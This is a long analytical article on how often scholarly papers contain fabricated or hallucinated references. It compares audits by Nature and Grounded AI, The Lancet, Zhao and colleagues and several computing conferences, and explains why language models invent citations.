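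The software may also have missed some invented references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models and identified 13 fabricated references. The automated first pass had listed only five of them as possible fabrications and classed the other eight as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of the preprint they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. If Grounded AI's tool has a similar weakness, some affected publications will have received low scores and never reached the journalists.

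### From five publishers to 7 million publications

Most of the literature comes from publishers that Grounded AI did not sample. Van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière (2024) found in *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* that the five largest publishers produced 37% of the journal articles in the Dimensions database in 2021 and 38% of those in OpenAlex. The five publishers that Grounded AI sampled included Sage instead of MDPI, so their combined share that year must have been smaller. The largest publishers have a higher share in Web of Science, at 59%, because that index leaves out most small independent journals.

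Suppose, generously, that the five publishers Nature sampled account for 37% of the 7 million publications. At the observed rate, about 41,000 of their publications would contain an invalid reference. The other 70,000 in the estimate would come from publishers outside the sample. The total would be about 76,000 if those publishers had half the observed rate, and about 181,000 if they had twice that rate.

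Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Nature that the true number of hallucinated references is "almost certainly higher", because big publishers have more resources for checking citations systematically than small ones. Her argument assumes that big publishers use those resources to check references, that their checks work, and that small publishers receive manuscripts whose references are at least as bad.

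Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, offers some support for the first two assumptions. He says the tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions it screens for publishers as in published work, and he takes this to mean that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But the comparison uses flagged citations, not confirmed cases. Journals also reject many submissions for other reasons, so invalid references can be kept out of print without any editor having checked them.

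Evidence from accepted papers, however, suggests that editing and peer review removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 manuscripts with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. The result does not distinguish between large and small publishers.

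A publisher's size may not be a good guide to its rate of invalid references. Maxim Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references in his group's data were disproportionately in large open-access journals and publishers. One publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Topaz did not name it, and warned that comparisons between publishers would mislead unless they were adjusted for the volume and type of papers. Open access does not separate the five publishers in Nature's analysis from the rest either. According to *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), a company press release, over 53% of the primary research articles that Springer Nature published in 2025 were open access.

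Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found markedly fewer hallucinated references in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly more in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend between them. Weber-Boer's conclusion may well be right, especially if the least selective journals mostly belong to publishers outside the sample, but "almost certainly" is too strong for an argument based only on resources.

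Differences between fields could bias the estimate in either direction. Zhao and colleagues found much higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. The biomedical articles from Europe PMC in the sample probably lower the estimate. Equal quotas may raise it, because they give Sage and Taylor & Francis, which publish a lot of social science, far more weight than their output justifies.

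The quotas could also skew the estimate if Elsevier's rate differs from the other publishers'. Elsevier published over 795,000 articles in 2025, according to *Corporate Responsibility*, a report by its parent company, RELX, yet only about 820 publications in the sample were Elsevier's. If 20 of the 65 cases came from Elsevier and the rest were split equally among the other four publishers, weighting by the OpenAlex shares would raise the estimate to about 128,000. If only eight came from Elsevier, the estimate would fall to about 99,000. Nature has the actual split but did not publish it.

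The total of 7 million is uncertain too. *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, a statement from the publishers' trade association STM, reports that nearly 2 million "gold" open-access articles, which the publisher makes free to read immediately, made up 44% of the journal articles, reviews and conference papers of 2025. That implies a total of about 4.5 million, of which about 71,000 would have an invalid reference at Nature's rate. The other 2.5 million publications in Nature's total would have to be mostly books, book chapters and items that STM does not count as research.

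Some of those items may have no references, and therefore no invalid ones. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of the OpenAlex index, found that 64% of the index's records show no references. That figure overstates the share of works without references, because OpenAlex drops any reference to a work it does not index. But *No Deal* (2021), a study of German researchers' publishing habits, looked at a small sample of "articles" without references in Dimensions and found that many were corrections, errata or tables of contents.

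Publications without references don't bias the estimate if they made up the same proportion of the sample as of the 7 million. If Grounded AI sampled only publications with reference lists, which would be natural for a company testing a reference checker, the estimate is too high. For example, if a fifth of the 7 million had no references, the estimate would fall to about 89,000. Nature doesn't say in the feature whether the company filtered the sample this way.

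### Real works that a search cannot find

İlter's audit also shows that a count of invalid references can be far too high. The first version of the preprint, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced to any work. In November, İlter withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14%. The original software had read the references from PDF files, losing spaces between words and joining DOIs to the text that followed. İlter located 731 of the 939 citations originally counted as invalid in the papers' source files. Of these, 652 led to the cited work, and none was a fabrication.

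Nature's count is much less prone to this kind of failure, because a person tried to find the cited work before calling any reference invalid. But a person can also fail to find a real work. Badalova and Mayr list unindexed works among the limitations of the large audits, and there are many such works. Van Bellen and colleagues found that OpenAlex covered 63% of active journals using Open Journal Systems, free software popular with small publishers. Dimensions covered 56% and Web of Science only 1%.

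The journalists put doubtful references to regional, non-English journals in the "unclear" group, which keeps most of this error out of the 65, though some may remain. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, had three reviewers independently check 500 results from their automated system. The reviewers judged 91% of its verdicts correct but agreed only moderately with each other, so careful reviewers can differ over whether a reference is fabricated. Naddaf and Quill don't say whether a second person repeated Nature's checks. If 9% of the 65 publications were included by mistake, the estimate would drop to about 101,000.

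That is a pessimistic assumption, because Nature reached its figure after a manual search, while the 91% describes software. Also, a single wrong verdict removes a publication from the count only if the publication has no other invalid reference, and the top-ranked publications tended to have several suspicious references.

### How much of the 1.6% is due to AI?

Human mistakes weaken the claim about AI more than they weaken the count, because a reference that an author garbled beyond recognition is still invalid under Nature's rule.

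To separate human errors from AI ones, Grounded AI and Nature could repeat the whole procedure on publications from before language models spread, such as those from 2019. The difference between the rates of invalid references in 2019 and 2025 would be a reasonable estimate of the increase since then. Naddaf and Quill report no such comparison, so the size of the increase is unknown.

An audit in The Lancet gives a rough idea of how much of the figure reflects growth since 2023. Topaz and colleagues applied one method to several years of biomedical papers and found that the share with a fabricated reference was about six times as high in 2025 as in 2023. If the rate in Nature's sample had grown by the same factor, 10 or 11 of its 65 cases would have been expected at the 2023 rate, and growth since then would account for about 93,000 publications. This is only an illustration, because the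 Lancet audit covered a different literature and excluded references without a PubMed identifier. AI may also have caused some of the cases in 2023, when ChatGPT was already in use.

A true baseline would probably reduce the AI share of the estimate, but not to anywhere near zero. Including the missing papers below the top 100 could easily add more than the baseline subtracts.

### Who has an interest in the number?

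Grounded AI sells a tool that finds fake citations, so it benefits from a high estimate. In his article on fake citations, Morley tells publishers that failing to get ahead of the problem "may be a severe risk to longevity", then says that the company's tool found all of his examples.

The journalists' checks protect the count of 65 from this interest, but they don't protect the sample. Grounded AI drew the sample, and if the draw favoured suspicious papers, the rate would be too high even if every later check were perfect. There is no sign that this happened, but outsiders have to take the sample's randomness on trust. A list of the sampled publications would let them test it.

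The company also has a reason not to embarrass any one publisher, because the five it audited are potential customers. Nature is in an awkward position too, because its owner, Springer Nature, is one of the five, and a table of results by publisher would have ranked it against its competitors. The news team is editorially independent, but readers cannot check its statement that there was no clear trend across publishers.

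Weber-Boer, who argues for a higher number, also has a connection to the publisher. Naddaf and Quill disclose that the Holtzbrinck Publishing Group operates her employer, Digital Science, and is the majority shareholder of Springer Nature. Her argument implies that big publishers check references better than small ones, which suits a big publisher but may also be true.

### Tens or hundreds of thousands?

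Nature's cautious phrase, "tens of thousands", holds up against nearly all of these doubts. Even if no publications outside the five publishers had invalid references, the sample's rate would still give about 41,000 affected publications, assuming the five publishers account for 37% of the total. The lower end of the confidence interval would then give about 32,000. The phrase would be wrong only if several errors had all inflated the estimate, or if AI caused only a small part of the invalid references.

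Morley's figure of "hundreds of thousands" can be right only if more publications were affected than the journalists confirmed. If 300 further publications carried some risk, about one in six of them would have to be affected for the total to reach 200,000. That is quite possible, but Morley gave the number as the company's estimate without saying that it depended on papers nobody at Nature had checked.

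He may also have been counting a wider range of faulty references. His post of 3 April mentions "fake/frankenstein citations", and some of these could pass Nature's test, such as the reference that gave a real paper on fat cells the wrong authors. Including them would give a larger number.

Morley also says in his post that the study covered the top five publishers, but it is unclear whether his estimate is for them alone or for the whole literature. If he meant the five alone, 200,000 affected papers out of about 2.6 million would be a rate of 7.7%. The sample would then need to contain about 317 affected publications, so nearly all of the few hundred that the software flagged as risky would have to be genuine cases. That is hard to believe, since the journalists found that 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications were false alarms.

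## What have other audits of recent papers found?

Several other groups have searched papers from 2025 for invented references. Most of their results lie between one paper in 458, in open-access biomedical journals, and about one in 20, at two computing conferences. Nature's estimate of 1.6% is about one in 63. Differences between fields explain part of this range, but more of it seems to come from which references each group could check and what it counted as invented.

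### The Lancet audit

For their Lancet letter, Topaz and colleagues audited the open-access part of PubMed Central from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that this covered 2,471,758 papers with about 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier, leaving out the other 28.5 million (23%). Practical Neurology says this was a PubMed identifier, the number attached to each record in the main biomedical index, but Badalova and Mayr write that a DOI was enough.

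The team's software looked up each identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the record with the text of the reference. After filters removed harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, the software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as a reference error, meaning a real work with the wrong identifier, if the cited work turned up in any of them, and as fabricated if it didn't.

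They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, CIDRAP reports. (Retraction Watch's figure of 4,406 looks like a misprint.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to 18 February.

News reports also mention a twelvefold rise, which is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes this in his summary from the rise in the share of papers affected. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers affected rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and tenfold by early 2026.

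Some of the cases suggest more than carelessness. Two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider this consistent with a paper mill. In the paper where 18 of 30 references were fabricated, on a technique for diverting urine after surgery, the fabricated references all had titles that fitted the narrow topic, and they named real urologists.

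Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Topaz and colleagues find this worrying because doctors rely on reviews. But reviews usually have longer reference lists, and a rate per paper doesn't adjust for that, so review authors may be no more careless than others.

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The team estimated that the software's verdicts were right 91% of the time, but did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed, a gap that matters a lot for the comparison with Nature.

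### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues measured how many references each month they could not match to any publication. They used the rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary errors, which Nature's estimate lacks, and attributed the excess to language models. They did not try to determine whether any particular reference was invented.

They used four collections running from January 2020 to August 2025. Three are preprints: about 1.47 million papers from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 262,000 from bioRxiv, and 422,000 from SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is a random tenth of the recent peer-reviewed papers in PubMed Central's open collection, about 375,000 in all.

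Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe their matching rules in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title and searched for the other titles in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A title matched an indexed one if the two differed by at most three characters or at most a tenth of their combined length, or if one began or ended with the other. This step matched 95.1% of the references searched.

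A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and extracted titles again where the first attempt had failed. That left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a Google Scholar search. A reference no longer counted as unmatched if the search found the work or at least three other mentions of it.

The references that still matched nothing were a mixture of invented works and real ones that the search had missed. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression:

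$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \sum_{t \neq t_0} \epsilon_t\,\mathbb{1}\{T=t\} + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

Here $U_{ivt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in journal or conference $v$, matched nothing in month $t$, and 0 if it matched. The term $\gamma_v$ allows for venues whose articles are always hard to find, and $\eta_{ivt}$ is random error. The baseline month $t_0$ is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and $\epsilon_t$ is the increase since then in the chance that a reference matches nothing. The estimated number of hallucinated references in a month is $\epsilon_t$ times the total number of references that month.

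The same logic gives the probability that an unmatched reference is hallucinated. If $u_0$ is the unmatched rate before ChatGPT, that probability is

$$p_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t + u_0}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 0.2% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 0.5% match nothing now. The increase is 0.3 percentage points, so 60% of the references that now match nothing are hallucinated, though this calculation can't be used to tell which ones.

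The method depends on the other causes of failed matches staying constant. If authors now cite more obscure or very recent work than in 2022, the excess will include some real publications. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the estimated $p_t$ fell within the 95% confidence interval of the share that the students judged non-existent. With only 100 references per collection, that interval extends roughly ten percentage points either way, so the check rules out a large error but not a moderate one.

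By August 2025 the excess had reached 1.91% of references in SSRN, 0.39% in arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% in bioRxiv. An estimated 12,738 references across the four collections were hallucinated that month, and nearly two-thirds of them (8,140) were in PubMed Central, in papers from peer-reviewed biomedical journals.

The figure of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, and Zhao and colleagues extended an exponential curve to cover the last four months. They reasonably call the estimate conservative because their matching rules are lenient, but those rules don't make the forecast conservative.

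Zhao and colleagues also have evidence linking hallucinated references to AI that is more direct than timing. They ran an AI-text detector on a sample of arXiv abstracts and found more hallucinated references in subfields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). The same held for individual papers. Detectors make mistakes, but a second detection method gave a similar correlation of 0.36.

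### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

Papers with hallucinated references tended to come from less experienced researchers. Zhao and colleagues compared these papers' last authors with those on similar papers from the same month and field. Before 2023, the last authors on affected papers had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, because their output had grown faster than the comparison group's. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams.

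Newcomers may know the literature less well and be slower to notice a reference that doesn't belong. Language models may also have let some newcomers write many more papers without checking them. The closing gap favours the second explanation, but both could be true.

A hallucinated reference can also credit real people with work they didn't do. In the arXiv papers, the names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any known author. But the names that did match belonged to more prominent researchers, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those cited in comparable real references. They were also more often men's names, by 6.4 percentage points. The Schleider reference fits this pattern because it credits three real researchers with a review that someone in their position might have written.

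The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that language models suggested many of these too. If so, the distortion of credit extends well beyond the invented references. The evidence is suggestive at best, since inexperienced authors might favour famous names without AI.

### How many survive screening

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts, and by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in these were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got through. This is not the failure rate of a reference check, because arXiv does not systematically check references. Moderators often start from the title and abstract, and they stop some invented references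 only because those tend to occur in papers that are weak in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints survived into the published versions, but this figure covers only papers that were accepted. They started with 9,245 preprints that had an unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals or conferences had published 3,992 of these, and the figure comes from the 2,241 in PubMed Central's open collection. Journals may have rejected many of the others, and nobody knows whether the references contributed to any rejections. The figure does show that when a journal accepts a paper with an invented reference, it rarely removes the reference before publication.

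An invented reference can start to look real after it is published. Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even if it has found only the citation. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries with no traceable publication behind them had become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. An author who searches for an invented title may therefore get a result and take it as confirmation that the work exists. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works, warns in a statement on the Lancet audit that some fake citations have already reappeared in other articles and in systematic reviews.

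This contamination affects the audits too. An audit that accepted any Google Scholar entry would miss invented references that appear there only because Scholar indexed the paper citing them, so Zhao and colleagues required three mentions in Scholar.

### Computer science

Most of the other audits cover computing, where researchers took up language models early and conference proceedings are easy to download.

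*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language processing, including their workshops. Software checked the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and flagged those whose titles matched no known paper. It flagged references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked by hand, stopping at the first hallucinated reference in each. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if the closest work differed in at least two important details, such as authors and venue.

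Only a tenth of the flagged papers had a hallucinated reference. That was 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The rate was about 1.8% at NAACL in spring 2025, 1.9% at ACL that summer and 3.7% at EMNLP in the autumn. These are minimum figures because the search would not have covered, for example, an invented article in a medical journal.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four unnamed high-performance computing conferences. They looked for cited titles that did not exist at the cited location, ignoring small errors such as misspellings. They found none in 2021 and 38 such titles in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). The share of affected papers ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% across conferences. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is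 about 2% to 6%. The count includes reworded titles of real papers, which Nature's journalists would probably have accepted.

For one of the 38, the cited title did exist, as an unfinished manuscript on the networking site ResearchGate, with bulleted lists and empty figures. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of AI, but none of the affected papers disclosed using it for citations.

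*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references with no close title match, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that about 740 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers checked. The share of papers with invalid references stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% each year through 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

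An average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, and the share was at least 0.76% even in the years before ChatGPT. Many of those references were probably garbled rather than invented. The most common one, which appears in 16 papers, gives the wrong title for a real 2020 paper on the AugMix method. Xu and colleagues traced the error to OpenReview, the website where the conference publishes its papers. The site's "cite" button gave users the wrong title.

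The old rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. If the same share applied to Nature's sample, about 29 of the 65 cases would be left to attribute to the growth of AI. Nature's baseline was probably much lower, because its journalists would have found the AugMix paper with a web search, and Grounded AI's ranking favoured errors typical of AI. But the example shows how much the lack of a comparison with earlier years could matter.

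Denny and colleagues, by contrast, found no hallucinated references in computing-education papers before 2025. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. These numbers are small, and one 2025 paper from another venue contained seven of the study's 30 hallucinated references.

### Why the figures differ

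The table gives the share of papers affected in each audit. Zhao and colleagues mainly counted references, so for their audit the table gives only the rise in the share of papers with an unmatched reference.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Latest share of papers | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedicine | Title not found, among references with an identifier | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | 0.04% in 2023 |
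| Nature and Grounded AI | Five publishers, all fields | Work not found by hand | 1.6% in 2025 | Not measured |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | Title not found, or seriously wrong | 1.6% in 2025 | 0.9% in 2020–2024 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | Title not found | Up by 2 to 23 points since 2020 | Used as the baseline |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | Clearly false details | 2.3% in 2026 | None in 2021–2024 |
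| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences | Work not found, or two details wrong | 2.6% in 2025 | 0.3% in 2024 |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing | Title not found, or reworded | 3.7% in 2025 | None in 2021 |

Of the audits relevant to Nature's estimate, the one in The Lancet differs from it most. It found a fabricated reference in one paper in 458. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 7 million publications of 2025 would contain one, a seventh of Nature's figure. The gap may exist because the two audits covered different fields, because they defined fabrication differently, or because Topaz and colleagues could not detect most of the fabricated references.

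Differences between fields can explain only a little of the variation between audits. In The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues reported 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 PubMed Central papers for late 2025, or about 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive in August, about 20 times as much. Both groups examined open-access biomedical papers, so the difference must come from their methods.

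Definitions don't explain the gap either, because both groups counted references whose titles match no publication. The remaining possible explanation is the 23% of references without an identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article argued that most of the fake references are probably among these. Few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so publishers or the archive must add most of them later by matching each reference to a record. An invented reference will usually match no record and get no number. The reader cited a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit didn't cover that paper, because PubMed does not index the journal.

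For both groups' results to be right, a little over 1% of the references without an identifier would have to be invented. That rate is high but plausible for a group that contains nearly everything the matching software failed to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, although checking a few thousand of the excluded references by hand would probably show whether it is right. Until someone does, it makes sense to treat the 15,000 as a minimum.

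Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a figure at least as high as Nature's 1.6%. The share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, including PubMed Central. Their rate per reference implies an even larger share. PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means more than one hallucinated reference for every ten papers, even after allowing for the references that the study excluded. If affected papers had 1.4 each, as in the Lancet data, about 8% of papers would be affected. If only 2% were affected, they would need to average five or more each, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that most affected papers have just a few. The two estimates may differ because the 2 points are an average over a longer period than August 2025.

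Definitions matter much more within computer science, as two audits of NeurIPS 2025 show. According to Ansari, the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from the conference, and its staff confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 53 (1.1%) of them. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in 20 papers at the same conference had at least two likely hallucinated references, with a similar rate at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference.

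The two audits covered largely the same NeurIPS papers, so differences between fields can't explain the fivefold gap between their results. Russinovich and colleagues also counted references to real papers with substantially wrong author lists, and their "likely" cases include software verdicts that GPTZero's staff might have rejected. GPTZero may also have missed many invalid references. The true rate at NeurIPS could be anywhere between the two results. Because audits of the same papers can differ this much, smaller differences between conferences or publishers should be interpreted cautiously.

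Small samples of unusual papers are even less reliable. İlter, who withdrew the figure of 17% for AI surveys, found that only four of the 50 papers contained a fabricated reference (8%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 19%).

### When the rise began

The audits agree much more about when the problem grew than about its size. Topaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used different methods, but both found the sharpest rise from mid-2024 onwards. The rise came slightly later at the conferences, where Sakai and colleagues found a ninefold increase between 2024 and 2025, and Xu and colleagues found hardly any change until 2025.

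All of these dates are well over a year after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay partly to publication time, since a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to print. Publication time can't explain all of the delay, because arXiv papers appear within days and their rate of invalid references also rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with AI search and research assistants that find and insert references automatically. Xu and colleagues similarly blame AI agents that write whole sections of a paper, but neither group tested its explanation.

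The audits also found that most affected papers have very few invented references. Xu and colleagues found that nearly nine out of ten affected papers had only one, and the Lancet data are similar. These are the papers that Grounded AI's risk score was most likely to rank too low for a manual check.

There is no sign of a decline in 2026. The Lancet rate for the first seven weeks of the year was well above the 2025 average, though the rate per reference was only about a tenth higher than in the last quarter of 2025. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. Sakai and colleagues had found 86 affected papers at ACL 2025, including its workshops. The two searches differed, so the increase is uncertain, but the 2026 papers had passed peer review at a conference whose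 members had seen the problem documented a few months earlier.

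## Why do language models invent references, and do the newest ones still do it?

A language model without a search tool has no list of publications to consult. It writes a reference as it writes any other text, adding one word or fragment of a word at a time according to how likely each is to come next. If a reference $r$ consists of the pieces $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and follows a passage $c$, its probability is

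$$P(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The formula does not include whether the publication exists. Existence matters only indirectly, because the model's training text may mention a real paper.

The Schleider reference probably came about this way. Its authors, title and journal each followed plausibly from the text before it, but the paper does not exist.

Language models cite famous papers more reliably because many reference lists repeat those entries almost word for word, which makes each part of an entry nearly certain to follow from the last. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern when they asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for lists of computer-science references. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent. When the researchers repeated their requests, real references recurred much more consistently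 than invented ones, and the most frequent were well-known papers such as "U-Net". That is what one would expect if the models reproduced real references from text they had seen many times and assembled the others afresh each time.

The models also did worse on recent work. About 28% of the references they dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with nearly 99% of those dated to 2025. New papers have had less time to be cited. The figure for 2025 was bound to be high anyway, because the models' training data ended before most of that year's papers came out.

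Even when a model names a real paper, it may guess the other details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at references that gave a real title and a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97% of them and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the rest. One likely reason is that papers often cite each other as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in far more text than the co-authors' names.

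### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

If models write references from traces in their training text, they should invent more references on subjects that people have written less about. Linardon and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They asked it for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references. Three were general overviews of depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance). The other three covered digital treatments for the same disorders.

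GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references it produced (19.9%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) had at least one error. The table shows the fabricated references in each review.

| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

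Depression is by far the most studied of the three disorders, with more than 100 trials of digital treatments, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. The real references on depression were also more accurate, with 64% free of errors compared with 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

Narrowing the topic had a less consistent effect. It raised the rate sharply for binge eating disorder, but the general review had the higher rate for body dysmorphic disorder. With only one review of each kind, a single bad run could produce such a difference. The contrast between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review, and because Xu and colleagues found large differences between subjects in a much bigger test. On average across their 13 models, 29% of references on computational linguistics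 were invalid, compared with 80% on digital libraries.

These rates are for references that a model writes on request, and they are far higher than the rates in published papers. GPT-4o's 20% is more than 70 times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. Evidently, either most references in papers don't come straight from a model's recall, or authors remove most of the invented ones before submitting.

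### Recall and retrieval

A model with a search tool writes a query, and a program sends it to a search engine or scholarly index and adds the results to the text that the model continues. Once that text contains a real title, the most likely continuation is a copy of that title. In the safest design, software rather than the model inserts the stored record into the reference list. If the model writes the entry itself, having the record makes the right details more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

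Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources. All ten systems dated from 2024 or 2025 and could search the web. Rao and colleagues called a link hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that test, between 3% and 13% of the links were hallucinated.

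They describe these rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive misses some real pages, and a dead link to one of those would count as invented. A working link may still lead to the wrong paper or to one that doesn't support the claim.

Dead links can come from a slightly outdated search index, which will return some pages that have since disappeared. For OpenAI's research agent and both Anthropic models, more than half of the dead links had once led to real pages. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any page behind their dead links, which suggests that they sometimes wrote web addresses from memory even though they had a search tool.

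Two of the ten systems were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems, and they suggest that errors may build up over many steps. But the results point to a problem with one agent more than with agents in general. Google's agent produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had the highest rate of all ten systems (13.3%). OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

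Most of the dead links were avoidable. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in each model's answers fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad.

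A search can also return a false record. *New Sources of Inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, lists conflicting sources and deliberately planted material among the weaknesses of retrieval. Google Scholar can create false records unintentionally, because it includes entries for works known only from citations. Aaron Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes one such entry, for a paper that doesn't exist, with 43 citations. A model that copied this entry accurately would still produce an invalid reference.

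### How an invention gets into a manuscript

The most obvious way for an invented reference to get into a paper is for an author to ask a chatbot for sources. Brett Duane and his co-authors did this for their dental paper, and the chatbot's suggestions included the false Cabanac reference.

A language model can add references to a draft even when the author hasn't asked for any. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported on a psychologist who had spent five years on a paper and kept her sources in a reference manager. She had used AI, among other tools, to revise her drafts, and she said that each revision added hallucinated references. She deleted some and kept others "to verify later, in case some of these were real", then accidentally submitted the wrong draft. Her account is the only evidence for what happened, but it is consistent with how language models work, since a model that rewrites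 a scholarly paragraph tends to produce what such paragraphs usually contain, including citations.

Language models can introduce errors even when they are only reformatting references the writer already has. A reference manager moves stored fields into a new order, but a language model writes the whole list again and can replace a correct word with a likelier one at any point. Author names are probably the most prone to error. If the old list says "et al." and the new style requires every name, the model has to supply the missing co-authors, which is where the models that Topaz and colleagues tested usually went wrong. There is little evidence on how often reformatting introduces errors.

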